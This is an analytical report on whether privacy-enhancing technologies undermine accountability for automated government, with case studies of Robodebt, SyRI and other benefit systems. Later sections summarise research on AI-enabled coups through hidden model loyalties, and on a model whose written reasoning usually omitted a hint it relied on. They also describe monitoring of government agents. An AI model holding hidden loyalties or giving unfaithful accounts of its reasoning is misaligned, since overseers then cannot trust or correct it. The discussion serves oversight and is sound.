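# Privacy-enhancing technologies and the democratic accountability of government by AI

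## What are privacy-enhancing technologies, and when do they clash with public accountability?

Privacy-enhancing technologies (PETs) let people use, share or check data while limiting what anyone learns about it. Encryption in messaging apps is a familiar example. Less familiar PETs let two health bodies count the patients they have in common without exchanging their lists, or let a customer prove that she is over 18 without giving her date of birth. NIST, the US standards agency, says the cryptographic branch of the field goes beyond traditional confidentiality, because several parties can get a useful result from information that none of them hands over.

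Governments hold large files on their citizens and leave more and more decisions about them to software. In a talk titled *Accountable Algorithms*, Kroll listed some of the uses, including purging voter rolls, deciding on financial aid, choosing taxpayers for audit and picking air travellers for extra searches. Citizens subject to these decisions have good reason to want PETs, which restrict what the state can see about them. They also have reason to worry, because the tools that protect a medical file can protect an agency's own models, logs and messages equally well. The OECD's *Sharing trustworthy AI models with privacy-enhancing technologies* (2025) lists privacy, intellectual property and "sensitive information" together as things PETs protect. The extreme case is black-box governance, the exercise of public power through systems whose workings neither the people affected nor their representatives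 can examine.

### What each tool hides, and what it leaves to trust

The ICO's *Privacy-enhancing technologies (PETs)* (2023), guidance from the UK's data-protection regulator, distinguishes input privacy, which prevents whoever processes the data from reading it, from output privacy, which prevents whoever sees the result from tracing it back to a person. Most of the tools below provide only one of these, so engineers often combine them.

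Encryption scrambles a file so that only someone with the right key can read it, which keeps out thieves, network operators and the company that stores the file. Users still have to trust whoever holds the key. The ICO lists the weak points as the wrong algorithm, the wrong key size, poor software and a poorly guarded key. If an agency encrypts its records and keeps the only key, its own staff can still read everything, but the encryption keeps out auditors as well as thieves.

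To make a digital signature, the signer uses a private key to compute a short tag from a document. Anyone with the matching public key can check that the tag fits both that signer and that exact text. This addresses what *Exploring the Relevance of Data Privacy-Enhancing Technologies for AI Governance Use Cases* (Bluemke, Collins and colleagues, 2023) calls the edit problem, which is that the recipient of a file cannot otherwise tell whether its keeper altered it before passing it on. A signature does not hide the document's contents or show that they are true. The checker must trust that the signer kept the private key safe and that the public key belongs to the signer.

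A cryptographic commitment is a short published value that fixes a hidden file, so that anyone can detect a later change to it. The owner runs the file, usually with a random string, through a hash function, which turns an input of any size into a short code. Coin Center's *How can Cryptographic Proofs Provide a Guarantee of Financial Solvency?*, an explainer from a cryptocurrency advocacy group, compares the result to a sealed envelope and gives its typical length as 32 characters. When the owner reveals the file, others can run the same function, and the codes will not match if even one comma has changed. The method also works for whole archives. *SoK* (Hicks 2023), a survey of log-based transparency tools, describes trees of hashes in which changing any entry changes the single code at the root. Until the owner reveals the file, the commitment hides it from everyone else. The public must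 trust that the owner committed to the right file and will reveal it on demand, because the mathematics cannot force the owner to reveal it.

A zero-knowledge proof shows that a statement is true and reveals nothing else, so a verifier can learn that a customer is over 18 without seeing her birthday. Combined with a commitment, it lets the owner of a sealed file prove facts about the file without opening it. There is some chance that a false proof will pass, but designers can make that chance very small. Coin Center claims that cheats will find it intractably hard to prove something inconsistent with the sealed data, but a larger problem is that the data may have been inaccurate when the owner sealed them. The verifier also has to trust the code and should check exactly which statement the prover chose to prove.

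Secure multi-party computation lets several parties compute a joint result without showing one another their inputs. In an example from the ICO, three organisations want to know their average spending. Party A spent £10,000 and splits that figure into random pieces of £5,000, £2,000 and £3,000. It keeps the first piece and sends one each to B and C, who split their own £15,000 and £20,000 the same way. Each party then adds up the three pieces it holds, which gives £14,000, £13,000 and £18,000. Those partial sums reveal nobody's spending, but together they make £45,000, so the average is £15,000. Real protocols add further steps to stop the pieces from leaking. The parties must still trust one another not to collude or enter false numbers. Even with a perfect protocol, A and B could share their figures and subtract them from the total to find C's.

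Homomorphic encryption lets a computer work on data without decrypting it. The owner sends encrypted records to a contractor, whose machine returns an encrypted answer that only the owner can decrypt. According to NIST's *Fully-Homomorphic Encryption (FHE)*, the "fully" homomorphic version lets the machine compute any function without the secret key. When several parties contribute encrypted data, they have to trust the holder of the secret key rather than whoever runs the machine, because the key holder may be able to read the others' contributions. Speed is the practical obstacle. In 2023 the ICO estimated that fully homomorphic computing was several thousand times slower than ordinary computing, though the gap was narrowing.

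Secure enclaves, also called trusted execution environments, avoid most of that slowdown. An enclave is a hardware-isolated part of a computer whose contents even the machine's operator is not supposed to be able to read. Data are processed unencrypted inside it, so the processor works at close to normal speed. The enclave can also produce an attestation, a statement signed by the hardware of which software it is running, which a remote user can check before sending anything. The user must trust the code inside, the chipmaker whose keys stand behind the attestation, and anyone who can touch the machine. Schneier (2025), in *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves*, reported on a cheap attack called TEE.fail, in which someone inserts a small device between a memory chip and its slot and also compromises the core of the operating system. The attack takes about three minutes and defeats the latest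 enclaves of three chipmakers. Intel's response, *TEE.fail* (2025), continued to treat physical attacks of this type as out of scope. This is a problem when a government runs enclaves in its own data centre, because the party that the enclave should keep out has physical access to the machines.

Differential privacy protects people from the readers of published results by setting a mathematical limit on how much a result can depend on any one person's data. Statisticians usually meet this limit by adding random noise. A smaller value of the parameter epsilon means more noise and stronger protection. In the "global" version, a central body sees the true data and adds noise before release, as the US Census Bureau did for the 2020 census, so the public must trust that body. In the "local" version, each person's device adds noise before sending anything, which removes the need to trust a central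 body but makes the results much less accurate. In both versions, each additional query weakens the protection. In the ICO's example, a yearly release needs ten queries at an epsilon of 0.1 each, so the total epsilon is 1 after one year and 5 after five years.

### Why publishing is not the same as answering

Transparency is the availability of information about what an institution does and how. Accountability is narrower. Many scholars use the definition in Mark Bovens's *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007), which describes it as a relationship between an actor and a forum. The actor, an official or a whole organisation, is obliged to explain and justify its conduct. The forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences.

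Each part of the definition excludes something. A press release is excluded because it has no forum. A voluntary briefing that the agency can end when it likes involves no obligation, and a hearing at which members may listen but not ask questions lacks the questioning. Scholars dispute whether consequences belong in the definition. Bovens includes them, arguing that the possibility of a sanction separates being held to account from the non-committal supply of information. The consequences don't have to be legal penalties, and the forum doesn't have to impose them itself. An ombudsman who can only expose and recommend still counts if parliament then puts pressure on the minister.

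Bovens identifies at least five types of forum: political (voters, parliaments, the media), legal (courts), administrative (auditors and inspectors), professional (peers and disciplinary bodies) and social (interest groups and clients). They want different information and judge by different standards, which he calls the problem of many eyes. Whether a system is transparent enough therefore depends on the forum.

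Publication alone can even weaken accountability. Hicks cites research on English local government, where requirements to publish datasets, with little explanation, replaced formal audits, although few residents have the time or skill to do an auditor's work. The same research found, though, that open data can help where official audits are corrupt. Hicks (2022), in *Transparency, Compliance, And Contestability When Code Is(n't) Law*, discusses a similar technical case, Certificate Transparency, a public log of the digital certificates used to verify the identity of websites. Anybody can monitor the log, but in effect only browser makers can punish a careless issuer, by refusing its certificates. That can put the issuer out of business. DigiNotar went bankrupt soon after attackers compromised it and its certificates were no longer trusted. The people exposed by the false certificates got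 no compensation from this process.

A forum can also hold an agency to account using material that the public never sees. In the UK, the Investigatory Powers Commissioner's Office audits police requests for telecommunications data by inspecting offices in person, though Hicks notes that it reaches only a limited number. *Accountable Algorithms* (2016), an essay that shares its title with Kroll's talk, argues that oversight is often possible with only partial transparency, provided that some technique ties what an agency discloses to what it withholds. Bluemke and colleagues use the term "structured transparency" for the aim of allowing a particular use of information while preventing others. They also point out that every new confidential overseer is another party who knows a great deal and could misuse that knowledge.

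PETs therefore clash with accountability when a tool blocks access to something a forum needs in order to question or judge an agency, and nobody outside the agency can restore that access. The ICO tells organisations to look for accuracy and accountability problems before they adopt a PET. Privacy can also obstruct accountability without any technology. UK public bodies may refuse freedom-of-information requests when the answer would expose personal data in breach of data-protection principles. Hicks recounts that Uber invoked privacy to impede drivers who wanted information about the system that managed them.

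### Four kinds of secret

Whether secrecy is a problem depends on what is kept secret. Governments that use automated systems tend to withhold four things together, and the case for secrecy is quite different for each.

The case for privacy is strongest for citizens' data. People rarely choose to be in a tax or benefits database, and once someone has copied a record, no technical limit stops it from spreading further. But this privacy interest belongs to the citizen, so an agency cannot use it to justify refusing to show a woman her own file or to tell a court how officials used it.

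The argument for keeping a government's model secret is that disclosure can make it less useful. A fraud model that fraudsters can study will catch fewer of them, and a government cannot recall a model once it has released it. This argument is weak for features that claimants cannot change, such as age, and weaker still once the agency has retired the model. It also applies only to disclosure to people who might exploit the model, so it does not justify withholding the model from an inspector. As Kroll argued, such secrecy leaves a person who suspects an error with little recourse, and an overseer with little assurance that the agency followed an acceptable policy.

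Officials' conduct has the weakest claim to secrecy, since it is what they must answer for. There are reasonable exceptions for live investigations, candid advice and security, but most of these expire. Secrecy is especially damaging here because of what Bovens calls the problem of many hands. So many people contribute to a decision that outsiders struggle to tell who did what, and they cannot do so without records of who set a threshold or overrode a warning.

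Trade secrets protect a contractor's financial interest in stopping rivals from copying the software it sells to the state. That interest is legitimate, but the contractor chose to sell to the state, which could have written a right of inspection into the contract. Inspection by an auditor bound to confidentiality would not hand the software to a competitor. Hicks nevertheless finds that companies are extremely reluctant to disclose anything they can argue is commercially confidential unless somebody compels them.

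In practice, these secrets are stored together. A single line in a log may contain a claimant's name, the model's score, the initials of the official who acted on it and a variable that the contractor regards as proprietary. An agency that encrypts the whole line to protect the claimant's privacy also protects the official and the contractor.

### A benefits agency

A hypothetical benefits agency receives 100,000 claims a year. A fraud model bought from a contractor scores every claim, and the agency flags 5,000 of them for investigation. The agency encrypts claimants' records, and it keeps the model secret so that fraudsters cannot game it. Both choices are defensible. Four people want to know whether the system treats claimants properly.

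| Who asks | What they need to know |
|---|---|
| A flagged claimant | That software picked out her claim; which facts about her counted; whether those facts are right; where and how she can contest the result |
| A judge hearing her case | Which rule the agency applied to her on that date; whether the law permits it; whether an official reviewed the flag; whether anyone has altered the records since |
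| An auditor | How the model performs over all 100,000 claims; how often it errs, and for which groups; who set the threshold; what the contract requires |
| A voter | That the system exists and what it is for; how many people it flags, and how many wrongly; which minister answers for it; whether an independent auditor had full access, and what the auditor found |

The auditor needs the most data. The 5,000 flagged files can show how many honest people the agency investigated, but the auditor also needs the other 95,000 to check whether the agency failed to investigate similar claims from a different group. The voter doesn't need any individual records and would learn little from the model's code.

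Neither of the agency's reasons for secrecy applies to the judge or the auditor, who do not file fraudulent claims and can work in private. It is harder to decide what to tell the claimant, who has the strongest right to an explanation. One explanation reveals little about the model, but the agency would owe 5,000 every year, and fraudsters who collected enough of them could reconstruct a fair part of it.

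## How has opaque automated government gone wrong, and did privacy technology play a part?

Courts and official inquiries have examined several benefits systems that resemble the hypothetical agency's. Their records show what officials hid and how, so we can check whether PETs played any part in the secrecy.

### Kinds of opacity

Jenna Burrell's *How the machine thinks* (2016), an article on algorithms that classify and rank people, distinguishes three sources of opacity. A company or a state may deliberately keep the system secret. The people affected may lack the technical skill to read its code. Or the system may use machine learning, in which software derives its own rules from examples, and those rules may be too large and strange for anyone to follow. A court order can end deliberate secrecy and an expert witness can make up for a lack of skill, but neither helps much when even the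 model's makers don't understand it.

In *Deep opacity and AI*, Müller (2025) also distinguishes three kinds of opacity, but sorts them by who lacks knowledge. With shallow opacity, the person affected doesn't know the reasons for an institution's decision, although the institution knows or could find out. With standard opacity, the experts don't know either, and with deep opacity they cannot possibly know. Müller's examples of deep opacity concern data more than models. Nobody can say what a dataset will reveal once someone combines it with another or applies a method not yet invented, so nobody can honestly promise that it is anonymous.

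The two schemes partly overlap. Shallow opacity roughly matches deliberate secrecy, and standard opacity matches Burrell's third source. Burrell's scheme leaves out deep opacity but includes a lack of technical skill, which Müller doesn't treat separately. Her scheme is more useful for judging governments because it sorts opacity by cause, which helps identify who could remove it. Deep opacity is mainly a reason to want PETs, and Müller names differential privacy as a promising response to it.

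### Robodebt

Robodebt was an Australian scheme for recovering overpaid benefits that ran from July 2015 to November 2019. Software took a person's income from tax records, spread it evenly over the fortnights under review, and compared the result with what she had reported each fortnight. If the two differed, the government asked her to explain. If she did not explain well enough, it declared a debt, which it could collect from later benefits, tax refunds or her bank account.

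Suppose a woman earned A$2,000 a fortnight for half a year, then lost her job and truthfully reported no income for the 13 fortnights she spent on benefits. Averaging spreads her A$26,000 over all 26 fortnights, so she appears to have hidden A$1,000 in each fortnight she was on benefits. In *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (No 2)* (2021), the Federal Court of Australia ruling that approved a first settlement, the judge said that ministers and senior officials should have seen this flaw, since many people on benefits have casual or intermittent work.

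The judge found that the government had unlawfully asserted at least A$1.763 billion in debts against about 433,000 people, and had recovered about A$751 million from some 381,000 of them. Other totals count different things. The class action had about 648,000 members, but roughly 202,000 of them had debts that the government had calculated from payslips, bank statements and similar evidence, not from averages alone. A statement by the Prime Minister of Australia, *Final report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme*, refers to more than 500,000 victims of a five-year scheme, which does not match the court's counts or dates.

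The use of averaging soon became known. By the end of 2016 the scheme was under heavy public criticism, according to a summary of the report by the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme, the public inquiry that later investigated it. A tribunal also rejected averaging in numerous individual cases. But officials concealed that the scheme had no proper legal basis. Catherine Holmes, who led the inquiry, wrote of "dishonesty and collusion" to stop this from coming to light, as quoted in IDM's *Robodebt report highlights automation risk*.

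It took years to establish how much officials had known. In 2021 the judge saw little evidence that ministers or senior officials knew the scheme was unlawful, and remarked that one should usually prefer to explain events by a stuff-up rather than a conspiracy. Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023) records that the inquiry then obtained over 958,000 documents from the government and heard 115 witnesses. Holmes delivered her findings in July 2023, eight years after the scheme began. The new evidence led to the Federal Court of Australia's *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (Robodebt settlement)* (2026), in which another judge set aside the orders approving the old settlement of about A$112 million and approved A$475 million in new compensation. He also let the claimants add a claim of misfeasance in public office, which concerns officials who knew they were acting unlawfully or were recklessly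 indifferent to whether they were. The parties settled, so no trial tested that claim.

### SyRI

SyRI (Systeem Risico Indicatie) was a Dutch system that linked government files to find people who might be committing benefits or tax fraud. A law in force from January 2014 let it use 17 categories of data, including work, tax, housing, education, debt and health insurance. A foundation working for the government replaced names, addresses and citizen numbers with codes, then ran the coded records against a risk model. According to the government, each risk indicator carried points, less probable indicators carried more, and anyone who scored above a fixed cut-off became a potential hit. The foundation decoded these hits and passed them to analysts at an inspectorate, who decided which people to report as worth investigating.

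The Hague District Court (2020) listed five SyRI projects since 2015, and the government confirmed that it had used the system only in so-called problem districts. The court gave no count of people harmed, but it found that a risk report significantly affected the private life of the person it concerned. A report could stay in a register for two years without that person's knowledge, because the law did not require anyone to tell them.

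The government kept the model, its indicators and the data used in each project secret. AlgorithmWatch's *How Dutch activists got an invasive fraud detection algorithm banned* traces this to a 2017 decision by the social affairs ministry. In 2018 the political party D66 drafted a motion to publish the algorithms or, if that was impossible, to have them audited. The responsible state secretary strongly advised against it, warning that offenders would adapt, and the motion never reached a vote.

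The government withheld the model from the court as well. It described SyRI as a simple decision tree that compared existing facts, but the judges said they could not check this, and they called the secrecy a "deliberate choice". They found that the law left room for self-learning methods, but accepted as an assumption that the government was not using deep learning at the time. Some later commentary claims more than anyone established. A University of Antwerp summary, for instance, calls SyRI a machine-learning algorithm.

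Nobody really uncovered how SyRI worked, not even the claimants who won a court case against it. A coalition of civil-society groups and two individuals sued in March 2018. Several municipalities, including Rotterdam, stopped using the system in 2019 under pressure from the case, according to Privacy First, one of the claimants. In February 2020, six years after the SyRI law took effect, the court held that the law breached the right to private life because the system's use was "insufficiently transparent and verifiable". It still declined to order the government to disclose the models, noting that the claimants could seek them in a separate administrative case.

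### Childcare benefits and home care

In the Dutch childcare-benefits scandal, the tax authorities used a learning algorithm to help assess claims, and it disproportionately flagged people with a migration background. *Reclaiming transparency* (Busuioc, Curtin and Almada, 2022) describes bankruptcies and lasting mental illness among wrongly accused families. It also reports that thousands of children went into foster care, but that figure comes from commentary and doesn't show how many removals the accusations caused. Victims who challenged the system were told that officials could not access the algorithm's inputs, and some officials reportedly defended decisions "because the algorithm said so".

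Journalists and members of parliament pursued the affair for years before a parliamentary inquiry reported in December 2020, and the government resigned the next month. By then it was clear that the authorities had wronged tens of thousands of families. Beyond the software, the inquiry blamed a harsh law, under which a small error could cost a family its whole allowance, and the courts that had upheld it. Accounts that blame the scandal on an algorithm leave out much of the cause.

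Idaho's Medicaid programme, which pays for care for people on low incomes, used a formula to set individual home-care budgets for adults with developmental disabilities. When budgets fell and families asked why, the state at first refused to reveal the formula, calling it a trade secret. A class action begun in 2012 led to its disclosure. In *K.W. v. Armstrong* (2016), a federal judge ruled that the budget tool was so unreliable that it violated the claimants' right to due process.

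### What did the hiding

Sorted by Burrell's three sources, the cases look like this:

| Case | Deliberate secrecy | Lack of technical skill | Complexity of the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robodebt | Officials concealed the missing legal basis | Many recipients were poorly placed to challenge the sums | None; the method was division |
| SyRI | The government withheld the model, the indicators and the data used | Hard to judge, as outsiders had nothing to read | Unverified; the government claimed a simple decision tree |
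| Childcare benefits | Victims could not see the inputs | Officials deferred to output they could not explain | Probably some, since the system learned from data |
| Idaho home care | The state claimed a trade secret | Families needed experts to find the faults | Little; it was a statistical formula |

Deliberate secrecy was the main barrier in at least three of the four cases. The complexity of learned models, which dominates discussion of black boxes, was clearly a barrier only in the childcare case, and even there the families could not access the inputs. Complexity may matter more as agencies adopt newer systems. *Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems* (2026) classes large language models, the technology behind chatbots, as opaque both in practice and in principle.

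The hypothesis that cryptography was not involved is almost right. To keep information secret, officials relied on a ministerial decision, a statute with no duty to notify, a claim of trade secrecy, and silence about legal advice, none of which requires a computer. A contractor's confidentiality clause did not decide any of the four cases, although such clauses get much of the blame in general discussion.

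SyRI is the partial exception because it used a simple PET, replacing names with codes, which the Dutch court described as a form of encryption. This kept the inspectorate from seeing the names of residents whom the model had not flagged, but it concealed nothing about the model. However, the government relied on safeguards of this kind when it defended the system. The judges considered the coding but still found the protection inadequate because nobody could verify how the model selected people.

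An earlier Dutch case is more awkward for defenders of privacy technology. In the Waterproof project, which began in 2005, investigators compared benefit recipients' water use with their declared living arrangements in 65 municipalities. The data-protection authority criticised the linking of records. In response, the investigators built a separate environment for linking records and developing risk profiles, which became known as the "black box" and operated until 2010. On the court's brief account, the privacy complaint changed where the profiling happened but did not end it.

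These cases give little evidence that PETs made government opaque, but they are also a poor sample for clearing PETs of blame. All four systems dealt with benefits, and all date from before agencies had much access to the more advanced tools. We also know about them because a court or inquiry eventually obtained enough evidence to act or, with SyRI, could rule without it, so cases in which encryption defeated oversight completely are the least likely to appear in the record. If an agency had encrypted its records and destroyed the key, the Robodebt inquiry might have received far fewer than 958,000 readable documents, and there might be no judgment to cite.

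The cases also give little reason to expect PETs to cure the problem. Even a valid zero-knowledge proof that the Australian government had calculated every Robodebt by the same averaging rule, fixed in advance, would not have made the debts lawful, because the fault lay in the rule. In the SyRI case, the government said it worried that citizens would learn the indicators and change their behaviour. A cryptographic proof could have addressed that worry by letting the judges check some facts about the model while it stayed secret. But an independent expert could also have read the model in confidence, which would have been simpler, and D66 had already proposed a technical audit. The obstacle was that the government was unwilling to submit to a check and no forum would force it to.

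### Explanation or disclosure

If deliberate secrecy is the main problem, the obvious remedy is to open the files. Busuioc and colleagues argue that the debate about AI has moved away from this remedy. They distinguish two kinds of transparency. In disclosure, outsiders see original material such as minutes, datasets or code. In communication, the institution keeps the material and describes it, choosing what to mention and how to present it. They write that the European Central Bank chose communication when it came under pressure to be more open, resisting access to raw information while promising clear explanations of its reasoning.

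They see the same move in "explainable AI", a set of techniques for making a complex model's results intelligible. Engineers commonly build a second, simpler model that imitates the first, and use it to identify which factors seemed to matter. The second model may not use the same inputs as the first. Engineers find such techniques helpful for debugging, but the techniques are flawed as a form of public accountability because the supplier usually builds the explanation, has a stake in how it reads, and faces no outside check on its accuracy. Once everyone accepts explanations as transparency, the supplier can also say that disclosure is unnecessary and so protect its trade secrets. Busuioc and colleagues found this risk in the European Commission's 2021 proposal for the EU's AI Act, under which a supplier could satisfy many of the duties while revealing very little about how its system worked.

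Joshua Kroll and his co-authors, whom the article quotes, take nearly the opposite view. They argue that disclosing source code is often neither necessary nor sufficient for accountability, and can be harmful when it helps tax cheats or exposes private data. Disclosure is especially likely to be insufficient for neural networks, whose results may depend on millions or billions of numerical weights. A claimant who downloaded all of them would still not know why the agency had flagged her. Other critics add that releasing too much technical material can make the few important facts hard to find.

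Busuioc and colleagues accept that most citizens will not understand a model by looking at it, but argue that journalists, academics and regulators can, and that these groups raise the alarm for everyone else. At present, such investigators often have to reconstruct a secret model from the outside by guessing at its features, which is slow and imprecise. On the concern about people gaming a model, Busuioc and colleagues cite the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin, who argues that in a well-designed system the way to improve one's score is to do what the system is meant to encourage, such as paying off a debt. Weak proxies are easier to game. For example, someone who learns that low water use counts as a sign of benefits fraud can leave a tap running.

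Both sides have a point, and the four cases suggest that the answer depends on what an agency discloses. Outsiders would have learned a great deal from SyRI's indicators and cut-off, if the system really was a simple decision tree. In the childcare case, a list of the inputs and the error rates for different groups would probably have been more informative than the model's weights. Robodebt's critics lacked the legal advice, but they already understood the averaging, so the code would have added little.

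Robodebt also gives the best evidence for preferring original documents to an institution's own account. A judge working from the material available in 2021 leaned towards incompetence as the explanation, but the government's internal papers later made that much harder to defend. Those papers came out because an inquiry demanded them and had the staff to read them, which is closer to what Kroll and his co-authors want than to simple publication. Holmes's inquiry recommended something similar for the future. Information Age reports that it called for government to open its business rules and algorithms to independent expert scrutiny, and for a public body with the power to audit automated decisions.

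## Does more capable AI make the conflict harder or easier?

The Robodebt inquiry read officials' papers and questioned witnesses to work out what the officials had known. That evidence existed because people had done the work. AI agents, programs that plan and carry out a series of steps with little supervision, could take over much of that work, and similar software could read citizens' files far faster than any clerk. Capable AI could also inspect secret files for a court or an auditor without passing on what it read.

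### Readers that cost almost nothing

The cost of labour once protected people from the state, even where the law did not. East Germany's secret police, the Stasi, relied on hundreds of thousands of employees and part-time informants. Computers later made it cheap to collect and store messages, but people still had to read them.

Language models have made it much cheaper to read messages in bulk, as a rough calculation shows. Suppose 10 million people each send 50 messages a day, and a human reader needs ten seconds per message. Reading all 500 million would take about 174,000 people working eight-hour shifts. If the average message has 50 tokens (words or parts of words), a language model would read 25 billion tokens a day, which would cost $2,500 at an assumed price of 10 US cents per million tokens. A better model might cost a hundred times as much, but that would still be far cheaper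 than the staff.

AI can also infer more from each record. Youyou, Kosinski and Stillwell (2015) found that a model given about 300 of a person's Facebook "likes" could judge her personality about as well as her spouse. This supports Müller's warning about what data may later reveal.

When AI makes it this easy for the state to read people's data, citizens have to rely on the law and on encryption the state cannot break. This strengthens the case for PETs that keep data out of official hands, even where courts supervise surveillance orders well, because the next government will inherit the same AI systems. But as strong encryption becomes routine, it will also cover more of the government's own files.

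### Fewer people to object

Anyone who wants to seize a state has long needed soldiers and officials to cooperate, and some of them may refuse. *AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) argues that AI systems could remove this limit by replacing those people. It warns that leaders could make an AI workforce loyal to themselves alone, that someone could hide such a loyalty inside a system that looks neutral, and that a small group could gain exclusive access to the most capable models. The paper is about coups, but its reasoning also applies to more ordinary secrets.

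Suppose 50 caseworkers at the hypothetical benefits agency each check 100 of its 5,000 flagged claims. Any of them might notice that most of her files come from one neighbourhood. She could refuse to sign the letters, call a journalist, or testify years later. If AI agents check the files instead, the pattern may still be in the logs, but only people with access to the logs can find it. If the agency has encrypted the logs, those people could be one minister and two engineers. Cryptography did almost nothing to hide Robodebt or SyRI, but it could do much more to hide a pattern like this one, because the agency would no longer depend on the silence of 50 caseworkers.

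Human witnesses were never a very reliable check, though. Robodebt and the Dutch childcare scandal both happened despite the many staff involved. Developers can also build some of a conscientious official's habits into software. Davidson and colleagues recommend training AI systems to refuse to help with a coup and testing them for hidden loyalties. But whoever controls a model can usually retrain it to stop refusing.

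### Decisions that nobody made

A court reviewing an official decision normally asks who made it and why. Suppose the benefits agency uses five AI agents to process each claim. One gathers records, another reconciles conflicting addresses, a third estimates income, a fourth compares the estimate with the claim, and the last writes to the claimant and stops her payments. None of them decided that she had cheated, because the fourth only compared two numbers and the last only acted on the mismatch.

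Errors add up along such a chain. If each of the five agents is right 98% of the time and their mistakes are independent, roughly 9,600 out of 100,000 claims would contain at least one mistake, although an auditor who tested each agent separately would find an error rate of only 2%. This is a version of what Bovens calls the problem of many hands, with the added difficulty that nobody can summon the agents to a hearing. Running the agents again may not reproduce a mistake, because language models usually choose their words partly at random.

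Detailed logs would help, and many agents write out their reasoning as they work, but that reasoning may leave out what determined the result. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Chen and colleagues (2025) added hints about the answer to test questions. When Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet used a hint, its written reasoning mentioned the hint only about a quarter of the time. Newer models may do better, but a judge should not treat such a log as a statement of reasons without some other check.

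### The United Arab Emirates

The United Arab Emirates (UAE) says it will be the first government to use AI agents on a large scale. In April 2026 its prime minister, Sheikh Mohammed bin Rashid Al Maktoum, announced that 50% of government sectors, services and operations would move to agentic AI within two years. Dubai Media Office's *Mohammed bin Rashid unveils framework to deploy agentic AI* describes the aim as "autonomous execution and decision-making". It doesn't explain how the 50% will be measured, so a licence renewal may count for as much as a tax audit.

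Some services were running within months. WAM's *UAE harnesses AI to deliver proactive, autonomous government services* (2026), a report by the state news agency, says agents in the emirate of Ajman completed their first trade-licence renewal in July. Dubai's electricity and water authority said it had converted 16 of its 21 services in less than 90 days, 13 of them supported by a system for reconciling payments. These are projects of individual emirates. The first federal agents cover procurement, tax auditing, customer service and technical support. In November the Cabinet approved an agentic AI strategy and FedAI, a shared platform for running the agents. According to The National's *Sheikh Hamdan oversees expansion of government AI ecosystem as 17 partners join* (2026), a public assistant called Mira will follow in March 2027.

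Many of these services are renewals and payments, where the citizen generally wants what the agent produces. Tax auditing is closer to what SyRI did. The April Cabinet meeting also approved a policy under which agencies collect data once and share them across federal and local bodies and the private sector. The Dubai Media Office says the policy safeguards privacy, but it also makes more data available to automated systems.

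The plan keeps human witnesses, at least for now. The government intends to train more than 80,000 employees in agentic AI, with help from the companies listed in Gulf News' *UAE enlists nine technology companies to accelerate government-wide adoption of Agentic AI*. But it will also assess ministers and directors general on how quickly they adopt the technology. Managers under that pressure have a reason to ignore a subordinate who thinks an agent is making mistakes.

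The UAE government's answer to the problem of long chains is a "control tower". In Gulf News' *UAE reveals AI ‘control tower’ as agents set to run government services*, Omar Al Olama, the minister for AI, says that every federal AI agent must connect to the tower, that it logs each action and each "thought", and that both AI systems and humans audit the logs continuously. He also says the government has ruled out agents for about 30% of services because the risk of a mistake is too high. With access to a log like this, the SyRI judges could have checked what kind of model they were dealing with. Al Olama presents the tower as a way for the government to understand its own agents, which is internal supervision. The UAE's parliament is mainly advisory, so accountability in Bovens's sense would depend heavily on whether courts or independent auditors can read the logs.

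### A search that reports one thing

The optimistic case begins with the fact that information tends to come in bundles. A guard checking a bag for a bomb can open it, and also see the owner's medicines and letters, or leave it shut and learn nothing. A sniffer dog avoids this problem by reacting only to explosives. Airport body scanners had a similar problem. Early models showed security staff a detailed image of each passenger's naked body, until software replaced it with a generic outline that marked suspicious objects.

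Dogs and scanners can only handle simple questions. A language model could read a whole medical file to answer one question about it, which used to require a person, who would then know everything else in the file. This ability also makes other PETs more useful, since multi-party computation and secure enclaves are little help if a human has to read the data.

Eric Drexler applies the idea to national security in *Security without Dystopia*. In his sketch, an AI system inside a secure boundary has access to raw data and may follow any clue, but it can report only specific threats. Human investigators may ask a limited number of questions, each tied to a case. Substantial evidence of a serious threat gives them access to more information, much as a subpoena would, and sensitive steps can require several key holders to agree. The limit on questions is important because 500 queries a month would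 let an agency pursue suspects without being enough to watch a population.

Drexler notes that the United States and the Soviet Union accepted surveillance flights and missile-site inspections under similar limits. This precedent shows that rivals will agree to narrow disclosure, but because people carried out those inspections, it doesn't show that rivals would trust an AI system to do the inspecting. Drexler lists complexity, reliability and trust as problems that grow with the size of the system.

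Nick Bostrom's *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019) explains why someone might want such a system despite the risks. Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. A black ball is a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that discovers it. If anyone could build a nuclear bomb from common materials, a few malicious people would be enough to cause disaster, and perhaps only near-total monitoring could stop them all in time. He imagines everybody wearing a device with cameras and microphones. Software would interpret the encrypted recordings, and a human officer would see only the suspicious ones. Bostrom does not claim that the urn contains a black ball, and he accepts that surveillance on this scale could help a tyrant.

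Even a very accurate filter would expose many innocent people. Suppose 100 people in a population of 10 million are planning an attack, and the software catches 99% of them while wrongly flagging 0.1% of everyone else. Officers would see the data of 99 plotters and about 10,000 innocent people. As promised, no person would look at the data of the other 99.9% of the population. The 10,000 innocent people would need the same rights as the claimants flagged by the benefits agency.

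### How a trusted model environment works

An AI system that reads secrets and reports only one finding could also be used to inspect the state. Bluemke and colleagues warn that every confidential overseer is another person who knows too much, a problem that a system that retains nothing would avoid. Shumailov and colleagues (2025) proposed a "trusted capable model environment", in which a capable model processes the parties' secrets under strict limits on its inputs and outputs and keeps nothing afterwards.

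Suppose a court-appointed inspector has a confidential list of people who say the benefits agency treated them unfairly. The agency refuses to hand over its rules, and the inspector refuses to hand over the names. They could proceed like this:

1. Both sides agree on a model, a question and a form of answer. The question might be whether the agency applied its published rules to everyone on the list, with "yes", "no" or "cannot tell" as the only permitted answers.
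2. An operator loads the model into a secure enclave. The enclave computes a hash of the model and signs an attestation, which both sides check.
3. Each side sends its secret in encrypted form. The enclave decrypts the files internally and signs a hash of each one, so that nobody can later claim to have sent something else.
4. The model reads both files and drafts an answer. A filter checks the draft for secrets before the enclave releases it.
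5. The enclave signs a record tying the answer to the model, the question and the two files.
6. The enclave erases the files and the working copy of the model.

Attestation can support the last step by showing that the enclave ran a program written to erase its memory, but it cannot prove that nobody copied the memory by attacking the hardware first.

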